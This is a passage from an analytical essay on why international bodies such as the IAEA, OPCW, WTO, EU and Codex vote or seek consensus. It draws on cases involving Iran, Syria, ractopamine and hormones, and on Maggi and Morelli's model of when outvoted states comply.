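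The effect of the June 2026 vote is much harder to isolate, because the United States bombed Iran early the same day (Ynet's *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access to nuclear*). The four sponsors say in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026) that inspectors had no access to any declared facility between the June and September meetings. Iran, Russia and China said in November that Iran had authorised every inspection scheduled at Bushehr in 2026. Both statements can be true if none of those inspections was scheduled between the two meetings.

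Before the September vote Iran warned that it would retaliate, according to Arab News' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Its Vienna mission's first reaction afterwards did not mention retaliation, according to The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*. By then Iran had little cooperation left to withdraw. Later that month President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. In November 2026 Iran said that inspectors could fully return only if attacks and threats of attack ended, which the Board has no power to bring about.

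### The power to name attackers, 2018

OPCW investigators had confirmed several chemical attacks in Syria's civil war, but they had no authority to say who was responsible. From 2015, a separate body run jointly with the UN assigned responsibility. It blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and that November Russia vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate (The Trench, a blog about chemical and biological weapons). Russia also vetoed several attempts in the Security Council to set up a replacement (Arms Control Association's *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*).

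Supporters of an investigation then took the question to the OPCW, where Russia has no veto. Britain, which blamed Russia for poisoning the former spy Sergei Skripal in England earlier in 2018, proposed that the organisation name those responsible for chemical attacks. Members met in a special session on 26 June and adopted the proposal the next day as the OPCW decision *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018). They voted 82 to 24 in favour, well over the required two-thirds (DW's *OPCW can now assign blame for chemical attacks* (2018)).

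The majority did not soften the text to win over the remaining opponents. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, records that Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment. Members rejected all five, none of which won more than 23 votes. The sponsors had revised their draft before the final vote, so they may have made concessions earlier, but by the end they knew they had enough votes to pass it.

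The session took only two days, but it came about seven months after the Russian veto. The decision gave the OPCW the power to assign blame without creating a means of doing so. In November 2018 Russia and China put forward a proposal that Al-Bab's *Syria chemical attacks* (2018) interprets as an attempt to obstruct the work. It failed, and members approved the money for investigators. But *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference* (Sanders-Zakre, 2018) reports that members could not agree on a final document at that month's review conference.

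In 2020 the new investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017. Syria had opposed giving them the power to assign blame, but they did not need its permission to publish their findings.

### Syria loses its vote, 2021

In July 2020 the Executive Council, a smaller body that runs the OPCW between its annual conferences, asked Syria to declare any remaining chemical weapons and production sites and to clear up the gaps in its original declaration, according to the American security news site HSToday. Syria had not met these demands by 12 April 2021, when the investigators issued another report. By then the OPCW had also attributed a 2018 attack on the city of Saraqib to Syrian forces.

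On 20 April, France and 45 other states proposed suspending Syria's rights. Negotiations on a text that everyone could accept failed, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*, and members adopted the motion the next day. They acted nine days after the latest report, but nine months after the Council's demands and four years after the attacks on Ltamenah.

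Syria lost its votes in the annual conference and the Executive Council, along with the right to stand for election to the Council or hold any office (Naharnet's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Votes to Suspend Syria's Rights* (2021)). The OPCW could enforce this penalty by itself, by not counting Syria's vote, but it needed Syria's cooperation to get the hidden weapons. The suspension would last until Syria had done what the Council asked in 2020, but Bashar al-Assad's government was willing to go without a vote. Russia complained in the Security Council that the decision broke with the OPCW's longstanding practice of consensus, according to a UN meeting record.

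Assad fell in 2024, and the new government opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that the inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. AP (2026) reports that the Executive Council restored Syria's rights on 9 July 2026 and approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile. Syria's state news agency says the Council adopted the decision by consensus (Eyon (2026), in *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*).

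The suspension may have given the new leaders one more reason to cooperate, but they had stronger ones. They wanted better relations with the West, and the day before Syria regained its vote, the United States announced that it would take the country off its list of state sponsors of terrorism. The suspension had been in force for more than three years before Assad's fall without getting Syria to hand over the weapons.

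### September 2013: agreement under threat

Syria had given up its declared arsenal much earlier and far more quickly. On 21 August 2013 a suspected sarin attack on Ghouta, outside Damascus, killed more than 1,000 people, and Western governments threatened military strikes. To avert them, Syria agreed under American and Russian pressure to join the OPCW and surrender its chemical weapons (The National, *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026).

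Syria joined on 13 September, and the Security Council adopted a resolution on its weapons before the end of the month, according to the Turkish news agency Anadolu. Either the United States or Russia could have vetoed the resolution. By 19 August 2014 the declared stockpile had been destroyed and a joint OPCW-UN mission had finished its work.

Governments moved about as fast as the OPCW did in 2021 and achieved much more, without a majority having to override Russia. Consensus deserves only part of the credit, because Syria gave in to the threat of air strikes, which Russia had a reason to help it avoid. If the threat had been less credible, the same search for agreement might have gone on for months.

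Syria's consent did not make its declaration honest either. The declaration listed 26 locations, and the OPCW has since said it has reason to believe there were another 100. The government used sarin and chlorine after the mission had left. A quick agreement can secure the cooperation a state is willing to give in public, but the organisation must then use inspections to find the rest, and those also depend on the state's cooperation.

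### Which decisions need the outvoted state

A majority can decide what an organisation itself does, such as having its investigators name those responsible for an attack, suspending a member's voting rights or referring a case to the UN Security Council. ICAO's Council did something similar when it found Russia responsible for shooting down flight MH17. But a vote cannot get inspectors into a bombed enrichment plant or reveal where a government has hidden its nerve agent. That requires the cooperation of the accused state, unless another country is prepared to use force.

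In November 2025 the Board took perhaps a week to demand access that only Iran could grant, while the referral, which its staff could carry out in an afternoon, took almost fifteen months. These votes do not quite fit the expectation that majorities act faster when their own staff can carry out a decision than when the accused state must cooperate. A majority loses little by adopting a demand, even if nobody obeys it. A penalty is more useful as a threat, so governments that want something from the accused state may prefer to hold it back.

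The need for cooperation therefore becomes clear mainly after a vote. Syria lost its OPCW vote as soon as members suspended its voting rights, but its chemical weapons stayed hidden until the government changed. Iran still refuses access to its stockpile after four votes since June 2025.

Outvoted states other than the accused can matter as much as the accused state. A majority achieves more when it can carry out its decision in the body where it has the votes. In 2018 Russia could not stop the OPCW from assigning blame, because the organisation had its own investigators and needed only money that a majority could approve. In 2026 Russia and China could not stop the IAEA from reporting Iran, but further sanctions would have required their acquiescence in the Security Council.

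The two decisions on Syria come close to a fair comparison of majority voting with consensus, since they involved the same accused government and the same rival powers. In 2013 the United States and Russia both wanted a deal, and the voting rules hardly affected the speed of the decision. By 2021 they no longer agreed, and majority voting let the other states make a decision in nine days that consensus would have prevented. But those states could achieve only what the OPCW's staff could carry out without Syria's cooperation.

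Both Iran and Assad's Syria had the support of Russia and China, and each had more at stake than its standing in an international organisation. A state without such allies might give way once it saw that it would lose, perhaps before anyone called a vote. Such a case would be easy to miss because it would appear in the record as just another decision by consensus.

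## Fear of defection: when an outvoted state will comply

Iran and Assad's Syria lost votes and refused to do what the majority wanted. A government in their position might still comply if it expected to gain more from later decisions than it lost from this one. *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations* (Maggi and Morelli 2003; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006) uses an economic model of that calculation to explain why some organisations decide by majority while others require unanimity.

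### The compliance condition

In the model, a group of governments faces an endless series of decisions on joint action, such as raising a common tariff. The action works only if every member takes part, in which case each gains a benefit B. The cost of taking part is low (θL) for some governments and high (θH) for others. B lies between the two, so low-cost governments favour the action and high-cost governments oppose it. A government's cost can change from one decision to the next, and the others cannot observe it, so the governments vote to find out how many are in favour. They choose the quota q, the number of yes votes needed, before any of them knows which side it will be on.

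Suppose a proposal passes and an opponent has to decide whether to comply. Complying leaves the opponent worse off by θH − B. If the opponent refuses, it avoids that loss because the action fails, but the others never cooperate with it or with each other again.

How much it would give up depends on U(q), a member's average gain per decision under quota q, counting both the votes it wins and the votes it loses. Governments value a gain at the next decision at only a fraction δ of the same gain today, and a gain at the decision after that at δ². Economists call δ the discount factor. Adding up δU(q), δ²U(q), δ³U(q) and so on gives δ/(1 − δ) times U(q). The outvoted government therefore complies if

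θH − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U(q).

Impatience is only one reason why δ might be low. A government that may lose office before the next decision has less to gain from future cooperation, and so does a member of an organisation that rarely makes decisions. If governments value a gain a year from now at 90 per cent of a gain today, δ is 0.9 in an organisation that makes one decision a year and about 0.48 in one that makes a decision every seven years.

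Unanimity does not have to meet this condition, because members act only when all of them have voted yes, and so none has a reason to defect.

### An example with five governments

Suppose there are five members, B is 1, θL is 0.4 and θH is 1.8. A supporter gains 0.6 from joint action and an opponent loses 0.8. Each government has an 80 per cent chance of being in favour, whatever the others think.

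| Governments in favour | Chance | Total gain if all five act |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32.8% | 3.0 |
| 4 | 41.0% | 1.6 |
| 3 | 20.5% | 0.2 |
| 2 or fewer | 5.8% | −1.2 or worse |

The efficient quota is three, because three supporters together gain slightly more than the opponents lose. In general, the quota is (θH − B)/(θH − θL) times the number of members, rounded up. Here the product is 2.86, which rounds up to 3.

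Multiplying the first three gains by their chances, adding them and dividing by five gives a U of about 0.336 per government. Under unanimity only the first row counts, and U falls to 0.197. Therefore, before they know their own costs, all five governments prefer a quota of three, provided that the losers will comply. By the compliance condition, the losers will comply if δ is at least about 0.70.

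When governments are too impatient to sustain the efficient quota of three, the best rule they can sustain is unanimity. Under a quota of four, an outvoted opponent still loses 0.8, while U falls slightly to 0.328 because members pass up some worthwhile actions. A quota of four therefore needs a δ of about 0.71, a little more than a quota of three. Only a quota of five removes the temptation to defect, because then nobody can be outvoted.

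If δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth about 3.0 to each government, and an opponent that stands to lose 0.8 will comply. But it would defect over a single exceptional decision with a net loss of 4. If δ is 0.45, future cooperation is worth only about 0.27, so opponents will defect even on ordinary decisions.

### Like-minded members, high stakes and side payments

Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule is easier to sustain when members tend to agree. Suppose that on half of all decisions the five governments hold the same view, with an 80 per cent chance of all being in favour, and that on the other half they form their views independently as before. U under a quota of three rises from 0.336 to 0.408, so a defector has more to lose, and the required δ falls from 0.70 to 0.66. Majority rule has less of an advantage over unanimity, which now yields 0.338, but an outvoted government weighs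 what it loses by complying against the whole value of cooperation, not just that advantage.

The stakes of an issue also affect compliance more directly. Maggi and Morelli consider an organisation that handles both sensitive and technical issues. A government that defects on either kind loses future cooperation on both, so it loses the same amount either way. But it gives up more by complying on a sensitive issue. For middling values of δ, the best arrangement is therefore unanimity on sensitive issues and majority rule on technical ones. In the example with δ at 0.9, the governments could keep a quota of three for ordinary decisions and require unanimity for the exceptional one.

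This fits the EU, which requires unanimity on foreign policy and on admitting new members. It also fits Blake and Payton's finding that a founding charter is much more likely to require unanimity when the organization focuses on security.

Side payments can help when outvoted governments value the future slightly too little to comply otherwise. If the majority pays each outvoted government 0.08, the loss from complying falls from 0.8 to 0.72, and the required δ falls from 0.70 to 0.68. With three supporters and two opponents, each supporter pays about 0.05.

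The improvement is small because larger payments encourage false objections. Supporters who expect the proposal to pass without them may vote no to collect the money. In this example, if every outvoted government receives the same payment, supporters start doing this once the payment exceeds about 0.09. The ozone fund is less vulnerable to this tactic because it pays only agreed incremental costs, which others can check. If δ is low enough, payments fail altogether because the governments that owe the money also prefer to defect.

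### Members with different alternatives

Maggi and Morelli assume that all members have the same prospects when they choose the voting rule, but the United States and Honduras face different prospects if the WTO collapses. The paper's conclusion suggests that a state with less to lose from a break-up would be harder to hold to a majority decision, and that the best rule might give that state a veto.

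Suppose δ is 0.76, and one of the five governments could gain 0.1 per decision through separate deals if it left the organisation. Staying is worth about 0.75 more to it than leaving, which is less than the 0.8 it would lose by complying, so it would not comply. The other four would. If the members give that government a veto and still require three votes, it never has to carry out a decision it opposes. The average gain of the other four falls to 0.266, but their future gains are still worth 0.84, more than the 0.8 they would lose by complying, so they would still comply. They also do better than under unanimity. *Optimal Voting Rules under Participation Constraints* likewise finds that giving some countries a veto can make cooperation possible when nobody can enforce decisions.

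*Optimal Voting Rules for International Organizations* (Caro-Burnett, 2020) extends the model to members with different gains and losses. When members are too impatient to sustain the efficient rule, the best rule varies their voting weights by issue, giving more say to governments that are strongly tempted to defect. When the action is all or nothing, a rule between the efficient one and unanimity is possible only if some members are less tempted to defect than others and can give way.

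Caro-Burnett suggests that the rotating seats on the UN Security Council serve a similar purpose to these changing weights. The comparison is loose, because elected members serve for two years and vote on many issues, so the UN cannot choose a new council to suit each decision. The model explains the permanent members' vetoes more simply, by giving full weight to the interests of the founding states and none to those of later members, although the later members must still be willing to comply.

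Caro-Burnett also lets members carry out part of an action, which allows arrangements between majority rule and unanimity even when all members are alike. When δ is 0.45, the five governments cannot sustain any majority rule if they must carry out each action in full. But they could carry out unanimous decisions in full and contested ones at about 23 per cent of full strength, assuming that losses and benefits shrink in proportion. An opponent would then lose only about 0.19, which is what future cooperation is worth to it under this arrangement. The average gain would be 0.229, compared with 0.197 under unanimity.

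Weakening a measure can therefore secure compliance when raising the voting quota cannot. Caro-Burnett adds that members might all vote for the weaker version because they know anything stronger would fail, and mentions the WTO and NATO as possible examples. An observer would see a unanimous decision and might not realise that some members had wanted a stronger one.

### Whether the others would really stop cooperating

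The threat to end all cooperation forever is the least realistic part of the model. Once a government has defected, the others would gain by resuming cooperation, and the defector may count on that. Maggi and Morelli acknowledge the problem and suggest expulsion as a more believable punishment, since the remaining members could keep working together.

Expulsion works well in the five-member example, which assumes that the other four can do without the defector. If the benefit stayed at 1, each of them would gain 0.348 per decision, slightly more than before, and they would have no reason to readmit it. But expelling Iran from the IAEA would not bring back inspections, and the ozone treaty would have achieved much less if its members had expelled a large producer of CFCs.

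A temporary punishment can be enough to deter defection. If δ is 0.9, suspending cooperation for three rounds is enough to deter a government from defecting over a loss of 0.8. But other governments must be able to see the defection, and some breaches are easy to hide.

Perhaps the most realistic punishment is to return to unanimity, which members can always do because it needs no enforcement. A defector would then lose only the difference in value between the two rules, about 0.139 per decision, and majority rule would hold only if δ were at least 0.85, rather than 0.70.

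The milder threat also reverses the result on like-minded members. When the five governments share a view on half of all decisions, the gap between majority rule and unanimity halves, so the required δ rises to about 0.92. Agreement among members therefore helps sustain majority rule only if they would respond to a defection by giving up more than majority voting.

### Decisions that do not need everyone

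Few international decisions fail completely when one member stays out. In an extension of their model, Maggi and Morelli let the benefit grow with the number of participants and exclude nonparticipants from it. Impatient members then fall back on a coalition of the willing, in which only those who voted yes take part. The WTO's substitute for the Appellate Body works much like this, because its members accept appeals only among themselves. For more patient members, the best rule may require everyone to act if support is wide enough, and only those who voted yes to act if it is narrower.

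Outsiders are harder to exclude from the benefits of a healthier ozone layer or a cooler climate. Even governments that favour a measure to protect them may be tempted to let others bear the cost. Maggi and Morelli leave this problem out of their main extension, but they expect their results to hold if little of the benefit reaches outsiders, or if supporters' costs are low enough that they would act anyway. Neither may be true of an expensive climate measure. In that case, the compliance condition understates the difficulty, because it covers only defection by opponents.

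At the other extreme, some decisions require nothing from the outvoted state, such as the OPCW's decision to let its investigators name attackers. In such cases the majority has little reason to fear defection, except that the outvoted state might retaliate by withdrawing cooperation elsewhere. This may help explain why majorities in the OPCW and the IAEA have repeatedly outvoted determined opponents.

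Refusing to comply also does not always protect the loser. In the model, a state that defects restores the status quo and avoids the cost, but the United States could not have done this by opting out of the shipping charge. The compliance condition also covers only what happens after a vote, so it leaves out the threats the United States made beforehand.

### Why a majority rule can go unused

Maggi and Morelli explain which voting rule members choose. In their model, members who choose a majority rule then use it, and each government votes in its own interest. The model therefore does not directly explain why an organisation whose charter allows majority voting would almost never hold a contested vote.

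The paper lists the WTO among organisations governed by unanimity, which describes its practice but not its charter. It also says it is hard to think of an organisation that has moved from majority rule to unanimity, but GATT and the WTO came close to doing so in practice. In the paper's model, organisations can only switch from unanimity to majority rule, because members admit newcomers only when it benefits them, so cooperation never becomes less valuable. GATT's new members had more varied interests, which could have made majority decisions harder to sustain, though consensus was already common before most of them joined.

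The result on high stakes partly closes the gap. Founders can require unanimity for subjects they know are sensitive, but they cannot foresee every issue that will become intolerable to one government. Few people in 1957 would have expected a definition of wine to lead to calls for Hesse to leave the EU. A charter may therefore allow majority voting on a whole subject, while members informally require everyone's agreement whenever the stakes turn out to be too high. The majority gives up little by making this exception, since an outvoted government would probably not have complied anyway. EU ministers made no exception for the asylum quotas of 2015, and several governments refused to carry them out.

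To make exceptions only when they are needed, members must be able to tell when the stakes are high. Maggi and Morelli assume that everyone knows whether an issue is sensitive, but a government facing an ordinary loss of 0.8 has an incentive to claim a loss of 4. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a supporter must decide whether to outvote a government that makes this claim. If the claim is false, the supporter gains 0.6. If it is true, the government defects and the supporter loses future cooperation worth 3.0. The supporter is better off giving way if it thinks the claim has more than about a one in six chance of being true. If a defection would only bring back unanimity, the threshold is about one in three.

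A modest risk of defection can therefore lead a majority to hold back on many decisions that the minority would have accepted. But if the majority always gives way, every opponent will learn to claim a vital interest. Members need a way to test such claims, such as asking for reasons, as the EU and Switzerland have proposed at the WTO.

This still does not explain why members so often agree on minor matters. In Maggi and Morelli's model, a government that opposes a technical decision votes no and then complies, so divided votes should be common. Macé and Treibich (2023), in *A Model of Repeated Collective Decisions*, offer a reason why they might not be. In their model, defection is impossible because decisions bind the losers, but members care more about some proposals than others.

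In their example with three members, some proposals give one member 5 and another 1, and cost the third 3. Others give one member 5 and cost the other two 1 each. Every proposal produces a total gain of 3, but if the members met only once, a simple majority would pass the first kind and reject the second. If they meet repeatedly, the two who lose 1 may vote yes anyway, because each expects to gain 5 on another occasion. When the two kinds are equally common, this is possible if δ is at least two-thirds.

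For the same reason, a majority may drop a proposal that would hurt the minority more than it helps the majority. Members make the efficient decision unless the voter who decides the outcome has too much at stake. If members are patient enough, every proposal they accept can pass unanimously, even when some of them dislike it. Majority rule can then affect what members propose and accept even if no vote is ever divided.

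Macé and Treibich look for the highest level of consensus that members could sustain, so they show that unanimous votes are possible but not that they will necessarily happen. They also assume that members are alike at the outset and can see one another's stakes, which is more plausible for ministers who meet every month in Brussels than for the United States and Tuvalu at the IMO. They treat decisions as binding, so their model fits the EU better than an organisation whose outvoted members can refuse to comply.

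## Legitimacy, package deals and secrecy: which explanation fits which case

Fear of defection does not explain why majorities also hold back from voting when the losing side would not have to do anything, as with the WTO's medicines waiver. The size of the required majority does not explain how often members vote either. EU ministers need a large majority yet outvote a colleague every year, while WTO members could decide ordinary business by a simple majority but never do.

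| Body | Formal rule | How often members vote | What an outvoted state can do | Record under pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Two-thirds, with majorities of developing and of developed countries | Never up to 2012, and probably never since | Break the rules or leave | No emergency decision; the 1990 cuts took over 14 months from proposal to force |
| IMF Executive Board | Weighted votes; a simple majority for loans | Rarely by formal vote | Record its dissent | Approved a record loan to Mexico 26 days after the request |
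| WTO | Equal votes; from a simple majority to three-quarters, with consensus for some matters | Not since 1995 | Refuse most amendments that change its obligations | Agreed the medicines waiver eight months late |
| ICAO Council | Two-thirds for standards, a majority for disputes | On some standards and on disputes | File a difference, or appeal against a ruling | Ruled on flight MH17 three years after the complaint |
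| IMO | Two-thirds of the parties voting, for pollution rules | Seldom; by roll call in October 2025 | Object or opt out | Postponed the emissions rules twice |
| Council of the EU | 55 per cent of states with 65 per cent of the population, for most laws | Every year; about one public vote in six has a vote against | Go to court, but comply meanwhile | Adopted asylum quotas in 13 days; several states ignored them |
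| IAEA Board | Simple majority for most decisions | Repeatedly on Iran | Withhold cooperation | Referred Iran almost 15 months after finding it in breach |
| OPCW | Two-thirds if consensus fails | Repeatedly on Syria | Withhold cooperation | Suspended Syria's voting rights nine days after a report |

Governments may also avoid a vote because a narrow win could discredit the decision, or because voting on one issue could wreck a bargain over several. They may want to hide their positions, or those that expect to lose may insist on consensus to protect themselves.

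### Legitimacy and the Codex votes

A rule that barely passes may have less authority with those who later decide whether to follow it, including the losers and the courts, companies and governments that took no side. If this is why majorities avoid forcing a vote, we would expect members to regret narrow wins even when the rule is not binding. We would also expect governments to be more willing to follow rules that passed by a wide margin.

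The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which the UN's food and health agencies run jointly, is a good test case because its food standards are voluntary. An outvoted government can ignore a standard without breaking any rule. Members can adopt a standard by a simple majority of votes cast, and abstentions do not count.

In 1995 members of the Codex Alimentarius Commission considered limits on the residues of growth-promoting hormones in meat. Europe had banned these hormones since 1988. According to the Codex secretariat's paper *Concept of "Consensus" and its Application within Codex* (2008), opponents tried to adjourn the debate and lost a roll call by 31 votes to 28. Members then adopted the limits by secret ballot, with 33 in favour, 29 against and 7 abstaining. Two years later they passed a standard for mineral water by 33 to 31. Many members were unhappy with these results because, with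 so many governments abstaining or not voting, a large number had not supported the standards.

That October, a British minister told Parliament that Codex limits were not binding (Hansard, 1995). But a voluntary standard can hurt the losing side. The WTO's agreement on food safety generally treats Codex standards as benchmarks, so a country with stricter import rules may have to defend them in a trade dispute. In the first ruling on the European hormone ban, a WTO panel told Europe to adopt the international standards or produce definitive scientific evidence of a health risk. According to Earthjustice's *European Ban on Hormone-Treated Beef Violates World Trade Organization*, a critical account by an environmental law group, the panel relied on the standard with 33 votes, despite the narrow margin.

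The members' own reaction fits the legitimacy argument better. In 1999 they changed their rules so that they would vote only after efforts to reach consensus had failed. They also considered raising the threshold for adopting standards from a simple majority to two-thirds. At a committee meeting the year before, FAO, the UN's food agency, had recorded objections that this would not help consensus and would make standards harder to adopt or amend. Members never agreed on the change. A 2002 evaluation again recommended two-thirds, and proposed that consensus should mean that no more than one member formally objected. In 2003 the Commission kept the simple majority and left consensus undefined.

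The closest vote came in July 2012, over limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle put on more muscle and less fat. The limits had been waiting at the last step before adoption for at least two years. According to the US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012), Ghana asked for a vote after another round of debate changed nobody's position, and the EU asked for a secret ballot. Members agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, decided by 68 to 64 to go ahead with the vote, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67.

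The EU immediately rejected the outcome. The European Commission's *Statement by the EU on ractopamine* (2012) repeated that an international standard was not justified while safety concerns remained. In October the Council of the European Union (2012) said that adopting standards by a slim majority "undermines the credibility and universal acceptance of the standards". Ministers kept the ban on the drug and on meat from animals treated with it.

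The Council of the European Union's *Ractopamine* (2012), a note to ministers written before the October meeting, dates the EU ban to 1996. The EU would almost certainly have kept the ban even if the vote had been 120 to 16, so its decision to keep it does not prove that narrow wins produce weak rules. The EU also had an obvious interest in complaining about the margin, since it had lost. The American reaction is better evidence, because the United States had won and its delegates still said that voting on standards should be a rare exception to consensus. They may have been thinking of future votes that they might lose.

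A later vote helps separate the effect of the majority's size from the effect of opposition by large markets. In November 2022 members voted to advance limits for zilpaterol, another growth drug for cattle, to the fifth of eight steps, but in a second vote they did not approve a change in procedure that would have allowed final adoption at the same session (University of Reading, 2022). The chair then consulted about 90 members. At the next session Britain proposed a footnote that might have made it easier for governments to decline the standard, and the EU proposed holding the limits just short of adoption, but neither proposal won consensus.

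Members adopted the limits by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions, according to USDA's *Report of the United States Delegate to the 46th Session* (2023). The American delegates called this a wide majority, but at 64 per cent of the votes cast it was four votes short of the two-thirds rule recommended in 2002. The margin was much larger than in 2012, yet the main opponents, China, Russia and the EU, opposed the limits to the end. Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023) notes that countries can choose not to put the limits into law.

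Legitimacy therefore explains why Codex members try so hard to avoid votes. They took all the other decisions of the 2023 session by consensus, including more than 400 pesticide limits. The votes are much weaker evidence that a narrow margin makes governments disobey, because the governments that refused to comply had decided to do so before the vote. In other bodies, the prospect of a thin majority does not always deter members from voting. Little more than half of the IAEA's Board supported the 2025 finding against Iran.

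### Package deals and votes on single issues

Suppose 100 countries are negotiating a limit on a chemical. Sixty want it and would each gain 2. The other 40 would each lose 1, because they would have to rebuild their factories. The negotiators add a fund. Each of the 60 pays 1 into it, and each of the 40 receives 1.5 from it.

| Decision | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Result of a majority vote |
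|---|---|---|---|
| Limit alone | +2 | −1 | Passes 60 to 40 |
| Fund alone | −1 | +1.5 | Fails 40 to 60 |
| Both together | +1 | +0.5 | Passes 100 to 0 |

If members vote on each part separately, the limit passes, the fund fails and the 40 end up worse off than before. They will therefore refuse to negotiate unless they know nobody can split the package. This is a good reason to avoid votes on single clauses, but members could still vote on the whole package, and everyone would support it.

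The 60 would each gain 2 from the limit alone and only 1 from the package, so they need a reason to offer the fund. The 40 might hold a collective veto, as developing countries do under the Montreal Protocol, or they might ignore a limit they had voted against. Package deals therefore depend on the majority needing the minority's votes or compliance, because a majority that needs neither can get what it wants without paying.

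If bargains across issues explain the lack of votes, members should seek consensus when they negotiate many issues together and vote when proposals stand alone. The large cases fit this fairly well. Governments negotiated the 1990 ozone deal and the Uruguay Round as packages and adopted both without a contested vote. Members voted on the findings that Russia shot down an airliner and that Iran broke its safeguards agreement, each of which left little to trade.

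The package-deal explanation fits the Codex Alimentarius Commission less well. Members adopt hundreds of separate limits by consensus, mostly because few governments object to them. Chairs also often reach agreement by separating issues rather than combining them. In the 2008 survey, chairs described taking Brazil nuts out of a sampling plan for aflatoxins, poisons produced by mould, so that the rest could go forward. A hygiene code for milk had been in development for more than 12 years, and developing countries worried that small dairy farmers could not meet it. Informal talks showed that a separate text for those farmers would settle the countries' concerns.

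The chairs warned that an issue left out of a text may come back later and create more work. A package avoids this, but it gives a government that dislikes one part a reason to hold up everything else. In an emergency, splitting off the urgent part may be faster, provided the governments giving something up trust the others to return to the rest.

### Secrecy and recorded positions

Gould (2016) compares six hypotheses for the spread of consensus and suggests that democratic governments like it because they can bargain out of public view. A minister who has accepted an unpopular compromise has no recorded vote to defend at home. Novak's interviews in Brussels support this, since ministers there avoided voting no mainly to escape blame.

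Payton adds that secrecy makes it easier to buy support. A government that accepts aid, a loan or a favour in another negotiation can stay silent on a proposal it had opposed instead of publicly endorsing it. She suggests that consensus despite a deep division between blocs is a credible sign of vote trading. But the losing bloc might also have given up or feared retaliation, so such consensus is fairly weak evidence on its own.

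Consensus hides less than these accounts imply. Voters at home may never learn that their government had doubts, but the other delegates can see whether it objected. A government that has made a deal for another's silence can therefore check that the other did not object, whereas a secret ballot would hide the vote from it.

The wish for secrecy cannot be the main reason governments avoid votes in Codex or on the IAEA Board. If governments avoided votes only to escape blame at home, they would vote freely wherever secret ballots were allowed, but Codex members can use secret ballots and still vote very rarely. The IAEA Board voted on the Iran resolutions even though press reports named the states that voted against them.

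Governments care about secrecy when they vote. More than two-thirds of those voting at Codex in 2012 wanted the ractopamine ballots to be secret. The EU, which asked for the secret ballots, may have expected some governments to oppose the drug more freely in private than in front of the Americans. Afterwards, only the EU and eight other countries recorded reservations. Even if all 27 EU members of the time and the eight other countries voted no, they would account for only 35 of the 67 votes against the limits. At least 32 governments therefore voted no without recording a reservation, although many African and Asian governments had openly opposed the limits.

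The 1995 votes give a rough idea of how much difference secrecy makes. At the same session, governments voted 31 to 28 by roll call against adjourning the debate and 33 to 29 by secret ballot for adopting the hormone limits. If those who wanted the limits also opposed adjournment, as seems likely, hardly any government changed sides in private. This is a single case, however, and a few votes either way would have settled the ractopamine decision. Secrecy might have made much more difference in the IMO's 2025 roll call, given the American threats.

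Privacy may be more useful before a decision than during it. One Codex chair thought delegates rarely change position in a full session but explain their real concerns more frankly in smaller groups. Another found nobody compromises on the most controversial issues in informal meetings either. In any case, members can talk in private and then vote, so the benefits of private bargaining do not explain why they give up voting.

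### Governments that expect to lose

Payton argues that states, powerful or not, press for consensus when they expect to be outvoted. She starts from the voting rules that two groups of states would prefer.

| Order of preference | Developing countries | Major industrial states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Votes weighted in their own favour | Votes weighted in their own favour |
| 2 | Simple majority with equal votes | Consensus |
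| 3 | Consensus | Simple majority with equal votes |
| 4 | Votes weighted towards industrial states | Votes weighted towards developing countries |

Industrial states would rarely join or fund an organisation that gave developing countries most of the votes. With that option ruled out, consensus is a natural compromise because it is both groups' second choice. This also explains why organisations with opposite voting rules, such as the IMF and the WTO, can both end up deciding by consensus.

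To test this, Payton looked at 102 organisations founded after 1943 whose charters did not simply require unanimity. Eighteen had written consensus into their rules alongside a formal vote. A major power was among the founders of 14 of the 18 (78 per cent), compared with 59 per cent of the rest. With so few cases, the difference is not statistically significant by the usual standard, since a gap of that size would turn up by chance about one time in eight.

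Half of the 18 had weighted votes and half equal votes. Among those with a major power among their founders, 64 per cent had weighted votes. Payton takes this as evidence that consensus was a concession to the states with fewer votes.

The numbers fit her argument but don't test it very directly, because she measured whether a major power helped to found the organisation, not whether any government expected to be outvoted. The 18 also leave out the UN General Assembly and the old GATT, where consensus developed through habit. Nearly every organisation has a member that expects to be outvoted, so the theory could explain consensus almost anywhere.

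Its sharper prediction is that individual governments will favour voting where they expect to win and consensus where they expect to lose. Several have done so. The United States worked to make voting harder at the WTO, where developing countries held a majority, but has repeatedly sponsored majority resolutions at the IAEA. Russia defended consensus at the OPCW after losing votes there. The EU told Codex that consensus was a fundamental principle, although its own ministers pass laws over the objections of some member states.

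The 2012 Codex ballots on ractopamine suggest the same. Governments voted 68 to 64 to hold a vote, then 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Both ballots were presumably secret, so nobody can confirm that the same governments were on each side both times. But the totals are what one would expect if most governments judged the procedure by the result it would produce.

The theory does not explain why the majority agrees to consensus. A government about to lose a vote always has a reason to ask for it, but the majority has an equally good reason to refuse. Developing countries accepted consensus at the Law of the Sea conference because the minority had something to withhold, as in a package deal. At the OPCW, Russia and Syria had much less to withhold from the majority, and they lost the votes on naming attackers in 2018 and suspending Syria's voting rights in 2021.

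### CITES and whaling, where members do vote

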